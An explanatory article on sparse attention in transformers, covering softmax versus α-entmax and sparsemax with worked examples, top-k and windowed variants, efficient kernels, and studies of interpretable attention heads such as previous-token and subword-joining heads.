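# Sparse attention and the interpretability of transformer attention heads

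## What does an attention map show, and what does "sparse" mean?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it now underlies most AI assistants. Components called attention heads carry out attention. At every position in the text, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can attend to. Anyone can print and inspect these weights, so people have long used them to find out what a model is doing. The 2017 paper suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and its appendix showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the structure of a sentence.

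In a standard head, every visible token gets some weight, however small. Sparse attention covers variants in which most tokens get zero weight. Engineers mostly want the zeros because they save computation. A smaller group of researchers wants them because a map with few entries ought to be easier to read. Whether it is easier depends on where the zeros come from and what the reader hopes to learn.

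### One head, one sentence

When an attention head processes "sat" in the sentence "The cat sat", it receives each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, which encodes the information relevant to that position; a key, which is matched against queries; and a value, which contains the information other positions can receive from it.

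To score the match between "sat" and each token, the head takes the dot product of the query of "sat" with that token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose the vectors have four entries and the dot products come to 0 for "The", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "sat" itself. The head divides these by the square root of the vector length, here 2, which leaves scores of 0, 2 and 1. (Dot products tend to grow with vector length, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones slow learning by pushing the next step into a range where its gradient almost vanishes.)

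That next step is the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| Token read | Score | *e* to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The head's output at "sat" is then 0.09 times the value of "The", plus 0.67 times the value of "cat", plus 0.24 times the value of "sat". For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* and with *d* as the length of a key, this is

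Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

The three weights make up one row of the head's attention map. The full map has one row for each reading position and one column for each position read.

### Many heads, many layers

Each head produces one weighted average per position, and averaging blurs together information that the model may need to keep separate. Transformers therefore run several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and combine their outputs. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block and arranged its layers in stacks of six. A feed-forward network follows each attention block and transforms each position separately, without moving information between positions.

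Each of these blocks has a skip connection (also called a residual connection), which adds the block's input to its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at a position is therefore a running sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier blocks have added to it. A token keeps its own information even where the map shows a head giving it no weight, because the skip connection carries that information forward. By the fourth layer, the position labelled "cat" also holds information that earlier heads have mixed in from its neighbours, so a weight on that column applies to the mixture.

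The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Every position in the encoder can attend to every other, but the decoder writes one token at a time, so each of its positions can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The decoder also uses cross-attention to draw on the source, with queries from the unfinished translation and keys and values from the encoder's output. Each of these three types of attention has six layers of eight heads, so translating one sentence produces 144 attention maps. GPT-2 and many later language models have only a decoder, without cross-attention.

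Even a standard decoder map contains exact zeros. To hide later tokens, the decoder sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. These zeros are in the same places whatever the text, so measures of sparsity count only visible tokens. The support of a row is the set of tokens with non-zero weight. The row's density is the share of visible tokens that are in its support, which is always 1 under softmax.

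### Why dense maps are hard to read

In the example, "The" had the lowest score of the three tokens and still received 9% of the weight. No finite score would have brought its weight to zero, since *e* raised to any power is positive. This hardly matters with three tokens, but it does with a thousand. Suppose one token scores 5 and the other 999 score 0. The first token gets about 13% of the weight, and the others share the remaining 87%, each getting less than a tenth of a percent. A reader who ignores every weight below 1% sees a head with one clear target and misses most of what the head averaged. The reader has to choose that cutoff, because the map doesn't distinguish the tokens the head used from those that got some weight only because no weight can be zero.

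Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, show the problem in a toy model with four layers and one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. The model gets the sums right, but information about each digit is scattered across all the positions, and the maps don't reveal a procedure that a person could follow. When trained with a penalty on every connection, the model still gets the sums right, but it uses a handful of connections that a person can trace.

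Some diffuse rows do useful computation, though. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) analyzed a small model of Python code that has to decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list. One of its heads spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole context. The value it reads is high at each opening bracket, so the average tracks how deeply the list is nested. The computation depends on all of these tiny weights together. From this, the researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Forcing weights to zero in a head like this would remove the mechanism instead of making it easier to see.

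### Four things called sparse attention

The phrase covers at least four techniques, which have little in common beyond the zeros.

In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) replaced softmax with α-entmax, a family of functions that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. The tokens that keep nonzero weight vary with the sentence and need not be adjacent, and the model learns separately for each head how readily to produce zeros. They wanted slightly better translations and heads that were easier to analyse, rather than speed. Their adaptive model trained at 75% of the speed of the softmax version.

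*Fixed windows and strides.* A designer decides in advance which positions each token may read, for example the nearest few hundred, every tenth one, or a local window plus a few tokens that every token can read. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, lists Longformer, BigBird and the Sparse Transformer among the models of this type. Vaswani and colleagues had already noted that full attention over *n* tokens takes work proportional to *n*², while a window of size *r* takes work proportional to *rn*. With a window, however, information from far away needs several layers to arrive. According to *Kascade* (2025), a paper on faster attention for long texts, such patterns work best when they are part of the model before its main training, and some models apply windows in only some of their layers. A zero outside the window results from the design, so it doesn't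 show whether the token was relevant. Inside the window, the weights can be as diffuse as in full attention.

*Top-k selection.* For each token, the model scores all earlier tokens with an auxiliary function that takes little compute, and attends only to the *k* highest-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large language model in which a small "lightning indexer" does the scoring and *k* is 2,048, on texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Zeros fill more than 98% of the longest rows, but the selected tokens go through ordinary attention, so each head still gives non-zero weight to 2,048 tokens. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most sparse mechanisms work this way, applying a softmax to the selected tokens. The zeros are also a poor guide to individual heads, because all heads in a layer share one selection,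 which the indexer learned by imitating their combined attention, and because the number of selected tokens stays at 2,048 however many matter.

DeepSeek said it aimed to process long texts more efficiently without losing quality, and later work on the method has had the same aim. Park and Hwu (2026), in *AttentionIndex*, report that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 use the same kind of selection, and they test both model families with contexts of up to a million tokens. At that length, choosing the tokens takes more than half the time needed to process a prompt, and they introduce a faster way to choose them.

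*Learned on/off gates.* An edge is one connection in an attention map, from one position to the position that attends to it. Draye and colleagues put a gate on every edge. The match between query and key sets the probability that the gate opens, and a closed gate multiplies the softmax weight by zero. Training penalises the expected number of open gates, as long as the model's predictions stay about as good as before. The remaining weights are not scaled back up, so a row can be completely empty, which α-entmax never allows because its weights must sum to one. These gates are designed to make attention maps easier to interpret, and have so far been used mainly in language models. Draye and colleagues rejected top-k for this purpose because, when applied to a trained model, a small *k* removes edges that the model's predictions depend on, while a large *k* leaves maps too crowded to interpret.

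Researchers developed α-entmax and gates to understand what heads do, and windows and top-k selection to reduce computation. Evidence that one of these methods helps a reader interpret heads does not apply to the others. In particular, top-k selection has spread through large language models since 2025, but this has not made their heads easier to interpret.

### Attention weights and model weights

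The word "weight" can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. A head computes its attention weights afresh for each text, while a model's weights are usually its parameters, which are set in training and stay the same for every input. Gao and colleagues made the parameters sparse, with only about one in a thousand non-zero in their sparsest models. They also limited neuron activations (the outputs of individual units on a given text) to about one non-zero value in four. Neither constraint makes the attention maps sparse. For example, their bracket-counting head attends to the whole context, even though its model has very few non-zero parameters. Barez and colleagues also treat feature-sparse, weight-sparse and attention-sparse training as separate lines of work.

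### Two meanings of "easier to read"

Suppose a map is sparse, and the only non-zero weight in every row falls on the previous token. A reader can conclude that this head attends to the previous token. This describes the head's behaviour, or head role, and a reader can check it by counting over many sentences. Sparsity makes this easier because there are fewer weights to count and no cutoff to choose.

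An attention map can clearly describe where a head puts its weight and still be wrong as an explanation of the model's output. Suppose a model translates "bank" as a riverbank, and a head at "bank" puts all its weight on "river". Concluding that "river" was the reason for the translation assumes that the head's output affected it, that the position of "river" still held the meaning of "river" at that layer, and that no other head had already supplied the same clue. Correia and colleagues make this distinction, writing that their work focuses on analysing head behaviour "rather than on explanations for predictions". Singh warns more generally that being able to see attention weights does not make them a faithful account of causes.

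"Faithful" is a technical term here, usually paired with "plausible". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They show its limits with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answers.

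Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive and its attention map gives the most weight to "superb". One common test is to erase words from the review. If the map is faithful, erasing "superb" should lower the rating, and erasing words with no weight should leave it unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes words contribute independently of one another. In a phrase like "not bad", they do not. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies whose results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They also warn against trusting a model just because its design is said to make it interpretable.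 Researchers once said that of ordinary attention, before tests cast doubt on it, and the same claim about sparse attention also needs evidence.

Ablation is the standard way to test whether a component matters. A researcher replaces the component's output with zero, its average value, or a value from a different input, and sees how the model's answer changes. The result may depend on which replacement is used. Gao and colleagues used averages. One of their tasks was to finish a piece of Python text with the right closing quotation mark, single or double, and they traced this ability to a circuit, a small set of connected parts, with 12 nodes. Across their tasks, the models still performed well when everything outside such circuits was frozen at its average value, but performance collapsed when only the circuits were removed. Both tests are needed, because the first shows that the circuit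 is enough for the task and the second shows that the model cannot do the task without it. Ablating a single attention head shows how much an answer depends on that head, but does not by itself show which of the tokens in the head's map were responsible.

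## How does a head give a token exactly zero weight?

A head that uses α-entmax differs from a softmax head only in how it turns a row of scores into weights. Softmax makes every weight positive, but α-entmax sets a threshold for the row and gives zero weight to every token whose score is at or below it.

### Trading score against spread

The two functions look unrelated, but both solve the same kind of optimisation problem. Take a row of scores *z* and consider every possible row of weights *p*, meaning every list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The average score under those weights is Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. If a head maximised that average alone, all the weight would go to the highest-scoring token. The problem therefore includes a second term, an entropy, which is larger when the weights are more evenly spread. The head uses the weights that make the total as large as possible:

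α-entmax(*z*) = the *p* that maximises Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + H_α(*p*),

where H_α is the Tsallis entropy,

H_α(*p*) = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ^α) / (α(α − 1)).

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) introduced the family in this form. As α approaches 1, the Tsallis entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, and the solution is softmax. At α = 2 it becomes the Gini entropy, ½ Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the solution is sparsemax. The paper built on *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2018), which identified the entropies that produce exact zeros.

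Whether a token can get exactly zero weight depends on how much entropy it adds, per unit of weight, as its weight rises from zero. With Shannon entropy, this gain is −1 − log *p*, which grows without limit as the weight *p* approaches zero, so every token gets some weight, however low its score. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) identifies this as the reason Shannon entropy cannot yield zeros. With a Tsallis entropy and α above 1, the gain at *p* = 0 is 1/(α(α − 1)), which is finite and equals 0.5 for sparsemax. If a token's score is low enough, this gain does not make up for taking weight away from higher-scoring tokens, so the token's weight stays at zero.

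At the optimum, moving a little weight between two tokens in the support cannot improve the total. So *z*ᵢ + (1 − α*p*ᵢ^(α−1)) / (α(α − 1)) has the same value for every token in the support. Solving for *p*ᵢ gives the threshold form:

*p*ᵢ = [(α − 1)*z*ᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1)).

The plus sign means that a negative number in the brackets becomes zero. (Correia and colleagues print the exponent as 1/α−1, without the inner brackets, in their main text, but the whole of α − 1 belongs under the 1.)

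The threshold τ (tau) is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Raising it lowers every non-zero weight, so only one value works for each row. The head computes τ afresh from all the scores in the row; it isn't chosen by a designer or learned in training. Whether a token gets zero weight therefore depends on the other scores as well as its own. The same score can fall below τ in one sentence and above it in another where the competing scores are lower.

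### One row of scores, three functions

Suppose a head at "sat" in "The cat sat" gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "sat" 1.6 and "The" 0.2.

| Token read | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.545 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| sat | 1.6 | 0.365 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| The | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

For 1.5-entmax, α − 1 is 0.5 and the exponent is 2. Halving the scores gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and τ is 0.2. Subtracting τ from the first two leaves 0.8 and 0.6, which are squared to give weights of 0.64 and 0.36. The result for "The" is below zero, so it gets zero weight.

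Sparsemax subtracts τ = 1.3 from each score and replaces negative results with zero, without the halving or squaring. Martins and Astudillo introduced it in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), defining its output as the row of weights closest to the row of scores in straight-line distance. With three tokens, the possible rows of weights form a triangle in three-dimensional space. The point nearest the scores often lies on an edge of the triangle, where one weight is zero, or at a corner, where two are.

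To compute τ, they sort the scores, work out how many tokens belong in the support, add up those tokens' scores, subtract one and divide by how many there are. Here two tokens qualify, so τ is (2.0 + 1.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3. "The" doesn't qualify because including it would give a threshold of (3.8 − 1)/3, about 0.93, which is above its score.

1.5-entmax halves the scores before subtracting τ, so its τ can't be compared directly with sparsemax's. In terms of the original scores, a token in this row gets weight only if it scores above 0.4 under 1.5-entmax or above 1.3 under sparsemax. If "The" had scored 1.0, 1.5-entmax would have given it some weight and sparsemax none, even after each function had recomputed its threshold.

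Peters and colleagues also give the condition for a row with only one non-zero weight. The highest score must exceed every other by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 10 when α is 1.1. The required gap becomes infinite as α approaches 1, so softmax never produces such a row. For any α above 1, the number of zeros depends on the scores. If all the scores in a row are equal, every member of the family gives every token the same weight, and even sparsemax produces no zeros.

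### A separate α for each head

Peters and colleagues used α-entmax in a translation model with a single attention mechanism, where a researcher can try several values of α and keep the best. Correia and colleagues trained a transformer with 144 heads, so even two candidate values per head would give 2¹⁴⁴ combinations to try.

They made α a trainable parameter instead. Each head has one extra number, *a*, and its α is

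α = 1 + sigmoid(*a*), where sigmoid(*a*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*)).

The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so α stays between 1 and 2. When *a* is zero, α is 1.5. A large negative *a* brings the head close to softmax, and a large positive *a* brings it close to sparsemax.

To train *a* along with the model's other parameters, the training procedure has to know how a small change in α would change the weights. Changing α also changes τ, and for most values of α there is no formula for τ. Correia and colleagues got around this by differentiating the condition that the weights sum to one, which shows how τ moves without solving for it. For α above 1, the result is

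∂*p*ᵢ/∂α = (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (*h*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ Σ*h*ⱼ)/(α − 1),

where *h*ᵢ is −*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, and *q*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ^(2−α) divided by the sum of that quantity over the support. For a token with zero weight, the derivative is zero.

In the example, at α = 1.5, the formula gives about +0.099 for "cat" and −0.099 for "sat", so raising α to 1.6 moves about one percentage point of weight from "sat" to "cat". Training raises this head's α if more weight on "cat" would make the translation more accurate, and lowers it if a more even spread would help. A single training run can therefore produce some heads close to softmax and others close to sparsemax, as happened in Correia and colleagues' model.

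How sparse a head is depends on the size of its scores as well as on α. If α stays at 1.5 and the scores in the example are halved to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the weights become 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08, so "The" is back in the support. Multiplying the original scores by five widens the gap between "cat" and "sat" from 0.4 to 2, which is just enough for "cat" to take all the weight. A head can learn either change by scaling its query or key matrix, which scales every score by the same factor. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that α alone does not determine sparsity, and they also measured the density of their heads. A head with a high α could still be dense if its scores were close together.

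Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) made this second control an explicit part of the head in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. If scores behave like random draws from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and the lowest widens as the number of tokens *n* grows, roughly in proportion to the square root of log *n*. With fixed α and fixed scaling, a head would then become sparser just because the text is longer, and might drop tokens it needs. To counter this, they multiply the scores by δ + β(log *n*)^γ before applying α-entmax. Each head learns its own way of setting β and γ from the token at the reading position. With δ at zero and γ at −0.5, the multiplier exactly cancels the widening. In a small language model with scaling learned separately for each head, the heads developed clearly different patterns.

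### What changes when a token is removed

Removing "The" from the example row doesn't change the other weights under 1.5-entmax: "cat" and "sat" still get 0.64 and 0.36. These already summed to one, so the same τ still works. The head's output is also exactly the same, because the value of "The" had been multiplied by zero.

Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, prove the general result that if a head keeps every token in the support, dropping any or all of the others, which have zero weight, doesn't change its output. The result applies to one head at one position, with every other vector held fixed, so it doesn't extend to deleting a word from the input text.

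Softmax has no equivalent. Without "The", its weights for "cat" and "sat" rise from 0.545 and 0.365 to 0.599 and 0.401. Duarte and colleagues also prove that if the dropped tokens held a share δ of the weight, and no value vector is longer than *B*, the output changes by at most 2*B*δ. For "The", which has 9% of the weight, the limit is 0.18*B*. The error can reach the limit when the kept and dropped values point in opposite directions. Someone who ignores small softmax weights can therefore bound the error by adding up the ignored weights and multiplying by 2*B*.

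Adding a token with a low enough score likewise leaves the existing weights unchanged, as Vasylenko and colleagues prove for any α above 1. Under softmax, every new token lowers all of them. In the earlier example, where one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, lengthening the row from a thousand tokens to a million cuts the high-scoring token's softmax weight from about 13% to about 0.015%. Under 1.5-entmax, that token gets all the weight at both lengths, because the gap of 5 exceeds the required 2.

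### Why the method stayed in small models

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention in 2016 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it performed about as well as softmax. In 2019, Peters and colleagues extended the idea to the α-entmax family. They used an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, and replaced softmax in both the attention and the output layer that assigns probabilities to the next word or character.

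The accuracy gains from 1.5-entmax came mostly from using it in the output layer. One task was to inflect words, for example turning "draw" into "drawn". With more training data, a model with softmax in both the attention and the output layer averaged 93.15% accuracy. Using 1.5-entmax only in the output layer raised accuracy to 94.36%, but using it only in the attention lowered accuracy to 92.32%. With less training data, using 1.5-entmax only in the attention raised accuracy slightly, from 82.55% to 83.20%. These results give little reason to expect sparse attention by itself to make a model more accurate.

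Later in 2019, Correia and colleagues put α-entmax into a transformer. Training ran at 90% of the speed of softmax with α fixed at 1.5, and at 75% when the model learned α. Both were fast enough for translating single sentences, but softmax attention then became much faster through techniques that α-entmax could not use.

The difficulty is finding τ. Softmax only needs the total of the exponentials, which a processor can add up in one pass over the scores. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) uses this to process the text in blocks without storing the full table of scores. α-entmax has no such running total, because its weights can't be computed until τ is known.

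The standard way to find τ for general α is bisection. In the worked example, τ has to lie between 0 and 0.42. The midpoint, 0.21, gives weights that sum to 0.97, which is less than 1, so τ must be lower. The next guess, 0.105, gives a sum of 1.28, so τ must be higher. The guesses converge on 0.2. Each step halves the interval but requires another pass over all the scores. For α = 1.5, Peters and colleagues found an exact method, but it sorts the scores, which is slow on graphics processors.

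Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *ADASPLASH*, measured how much slower these methods were than FlashAttention-2. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens. A training step took 0.98 seconds with FlashAttention-2. With α = 1.5, it took 3.61 seconds using sorting and 7.78 seconds using bisection. The sorting and bisection programs also used more memory, and in a separate test the bisection program ran out of memory on texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

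Their own program, AdaSplash, reduced the step to 1.03 seconds and used no more memory than softmax. It finds τ with Halley's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the sum of weights to improve each guess, and switches to bisection when a guess falls outside the interval known to contain τ. In their test with α = 1.5, this took three steps to reach the precision that bisection reached in 23. Like FlashAttention, AdaSplash recomputes scores in blocks instead of storing them. It can also skip any block of the attention map in which every weight is zero, which for the first time recovered some of the time spent computing the zeros. The sparse GPT-2 performed about as well as the softmax version, with a slightly lower loss on held-out text (3.263 against 3.283).

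*ADASPLASH-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro et al., 2026) reduces the search for τ to one or two steps. Its program first sorts the scores into a few bins and keeps only the count in each, so the histogram is small enough to fit in the processor's fastest memory. Solving for τ from these counts gives an estimate that is never too high and is off by less than the width of one bin. One refinement step is then usually enough to complete the search.

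When more than about 60% of the 64-by-64 blocks of attention weights contain only zeros, AdaSplash-2 trains as fast as FlashAttention-2 or faster, and at the highest sparsity it is more than twice as fast. Most of the time saved is in the backward pass, which computes gradients, because a token with zero weight has zero gradient and the program can skip it. The forward pass, which computes the output, is still slower than softmax in the paper's models, though the difference shrinks on longer texts. The program has to process a whole block if even one weight in it is non-zero, so an attention map with scattered zeros can be sparse enough to read easily and still bring no gain in speed.

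With this program they trained language models of 350 million and one billion parameters. On short texts, the larger α-entmax model scored about the same as its softmax counterpart, averaging 53.1% against 53.0%. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining information in long texts, it averaged 39.4% against 36.8% at 32,000 tokens. The advantage depended on how the models encoded word order. With RoPE, a widely used encoding, α-entmax did worse than softmax, at 23.4% against 27.3%.

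Generating text poses a separate problem. To write each new token, a model reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache). An α-entmax head normally has to read every key before it can tell which tokens get zero weight. Duarte and colleagues found that this took about twice as long as softmax at a million tokens.

EntmaxKV divides the cache into pages and keeps a short statistical summary of the keys in each. It uses the summaries to estimate the threshold τ and pick the pages likely to contain tokens above it, and the head reads only those pages. At a million tokens, the attention computation ran 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention and 5.5 times as fast as full α-entmax. The output is exact if the chosen pages include the whole support, but the faster selection rule doesn't guarantee this. On data from a one-billion-parameter model, it read about a third of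 the cache, kept 99.88% of the support on average, and changed the output by about half a percent.

The language models trained with AdaSplash-2 use α = 1.5 in every head, and Duarte and colleagues tested EntmaxKV on models from the same work. Unlike the 2019 transformer, these models don't learn α, so their heads can differ in sparsity only through their scores.

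## What did the heads of the adaptively sparse transformer turn out to do?

Correia and colleagues let each head learn how readily to set attention weights to zero, then examined what individual heads attended to. Some attended to the previous token, some joined the pieces of a split word, and one linked question words to question marks. Most of these roles also appeared in an ordinary softmax model trained on the same data.

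### The models and how well they translated

Correia and colleagues trained three versions of the transformer on each of four datasets of sentences paired with their translations. One version used softmax in every head, another used 1.5-entmax in every head, and the third learned a separate α for each head. All three had the dimensions of the original transformer, with six layers of eight heads for each of the three types of attention.

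They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches a reference translation written by a person. BLEU finds the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. Output shorter than the reference loses points, since a system could otherwise score well by producing only the few words most likely to match.

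Suppose the reference is "The cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "The cat sat on a mat". Five of the six single words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four. The fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 is about 0.54, or 54 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. One changed article has cost almost half the points, though the translation is fine. (In practice, BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set, which evens out such accidents.)

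| Translation | Training pairs | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 200,000 | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 300,000 | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 600,000 | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

Each sparse version scored highest on two datasets. Most of the differences are tiny, and the largest gain over softmax is 0.91 points, for learned α on English to German.

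To find out how much such differences mean, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared automatic scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.78 BLEU points, people preferred the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time, and at 1.06 points about 65%. A difference of 0.27 predicted their preference no better than chance. By that standard, a gain of 0.91 is weak evidence of better translation, and six of the other seven differences from softmax fall below the 0.52 points needed for 55% agreement with human judgements.

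The standard may be too strict here, because it pools all kinds of systems. Kocmi and colleagues found BLEU much more reliable for comparing a system with a modified version of itself. A gain of 2 points matched human preference about 90% of the time in those comparisons, against about 55% for unrelated systems. The three transformers are closely related, since they differ only in their attention function. But the table has only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much a model's score would change if it were trained again.

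The scores are also hard to compare with those in other papers. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that differences between common ways of preparing the text can shift BLEU by as much as 1.8 points, twice the largest gain in the table. The results do support the conclusion that the zeros did no noticeable harm to translation, so anyone who wants sparse heads for analysis doesn't have to accept a clearly worse model.

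### Heads that attend to the neighbouring token

The study of individual heads used the English-to-German models, which had the most training data. To identify a head's role, Correia and colleagues looked at which tokens usually got most of its weight. They then measured how strongly the heads in each model kept to three of these roles:

| Role and measure | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|
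| Previous-token heads: average weight on the previous token (median head) | 93.5% (3 heads) | 94.4% (3 heads) | 95.9% (4 heads) |
| Subword-merging heads: joining score | none above 80% | 83.3% and 85.6% | 88.5% and 89.8% |
| Question-mark head: average weight from a question word to the question mark | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

A previous-token head is one kind of positional head, one that attends to a fixed relative position whatever the words are. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) had already described positional heads in softmax translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They counted a head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In every head that qualified, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8, so these heads were easy to recognise even without weights of exactly zero.

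Correia and colleagues defined a head's confidence as its average weight on the previous token. Median confidence was 2.4 percentage points higher with learned α than with softmax. Each model also had one head that attended to the next token, with a confidence of around 95% that was only slightly higher in the sparse models.

The gains are small because a softmax head can also concentrate its weight if its scores are far enough apart. In a 20-token sentence where the previous token scores highest and the other 19 tokens tie, a lead of about 5.6 gives the previous token 93.5% of the weight under softmax. The most confident previous-token head in the adaptive model has an α of 1.91, at which a lead of 1.1 gives the previous token all the weight. The sparse head therefore needs a much smaller lead to produce nearly the same attention map.

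One of the adaptive model's four previous-token heads was dense, with an α of 1.18. It was the least confident of the four, which fits the idea that attention weights of zero help a head focus on the previous token, but the role evidently doesn't depend on them.

An average can also hide how a head behaves. A head with a confidence of 96% might always give the previous token 96% of its weight and spread the rest over other tokens, or it might give the previous token all its weight in 24 cases out of 25 and none in the remaining case. The first pattern is a rule with some noise, while the second is a rule with exceptions worth investigating. Exact zeros make the exceptions easy to find, because a row either includes the previous token or doesn't. Correia and colleagues compared the most confident previous-token head of each model on the sentence "We weren't far away last season" and judged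 that the adaptive one behaved more consistently, but they didn't count exceptions.

### Heads that join the pieces of a word

The role that differs most clearly between the models comes from how the text was split into tokens. Correia and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit. After 32,000 merges, common words are single tokens and rarer words are still in pieces. "Balloons", for example, becomes "bal", "lo" and "ons". None of these pieces means much alone, so the model has to combine them.

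A head in the first encoder layer of the adaptive model, with α at 1.91, seems to help with this. It usually puts its weight on the current token if that token is a whole word, but often spreads it over two or three neighbouring tokens from the same word if the token is a piece of a split word. It treats hyphenated expressions the same way. Overall, 99.09% of its weight stays within the current token's word, more than for any head in the other two models.

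That percentage includes the weight a token gives itself, so a head whose tokens attended only to themselves would reach 100% without joining any pieces. The joining score in the table avoids this problem for split words. For each one, Correia and colleagues calculated the total weight each piece gave to the other pieces and kept the largest figure. If "ons" gives 0.9 of its weight to "bal" and "lo", then "balloons" scores 0.9, even if "bal" and "lo" attend only to themselves. A word that isn't split scores the weight it gives itself.

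The best adaptive head scored 89.8%. The paper reports only that no softmax head scored above 80%, so the gap is at least 9.8 points, about four times the gain for previous-token heads.

To score well, however, a head has to attend to the other pieces when a word is split and to the token itself when a word is whole. A softmax head that reliably joined pieces but attended elsewhere on whole words would get a low score. The result shows that no head in the softmax model combined both behaviors, but the model may still have had heads that joined word pieces.

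Later work found subword-joining heads in softmax models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Correia and colleagues with discovering these heads, and cites Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) for finding them in large language models. Ferrando and Voita studied the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences of web text. To estimate each token's influence, they multiplied its value, as transformed by the head, by its attention weight, and measured how close the resulting vector was to the full output of the attention block. They used this method because attention weights alone may misstate a token's influence.

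They looked for heads through which later pieces of a word take information from earlier pieces, excluding heads that simply attend to the previous token. The heads they found were in the lower layers, as in the translation model, and were among the most important in their layers. They mattered only when the current token was a later piece of a word. Sparse attention helped people notice a role that heads also play in dense models.

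Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested what the joining does in the same Llama 2 model. They split words that are normally single tokens, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". Because the second piece is the same in both words, any difference between the two at "or" must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry it there.

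They ran the model on both words, copied the output of one attention block at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and let the model continue. In a late layer, the vector at "or" became more like the model's normal vector for "poor". Across 6,409 pairs of words, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap on average, more than copying the output of any other single component. Three heads in that layer together accounted for 39%. The same swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only about 6%, so the effect is largely specific to split words.

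Busigin and Pinter then copied the values and attention patterns of those heads separately. Copying the values from the first piece reproduced almost the whole effect, while copying the attention patterns changed almost nothing. This would be expected if the heads attend to the first piece in both words, since swapping two nearly identical patterns can't do much. The attention map therefore shows that pieces are being joined, but it could look the same for "poor" and "error" while the head passes on different values, which determine what the joined word will be.

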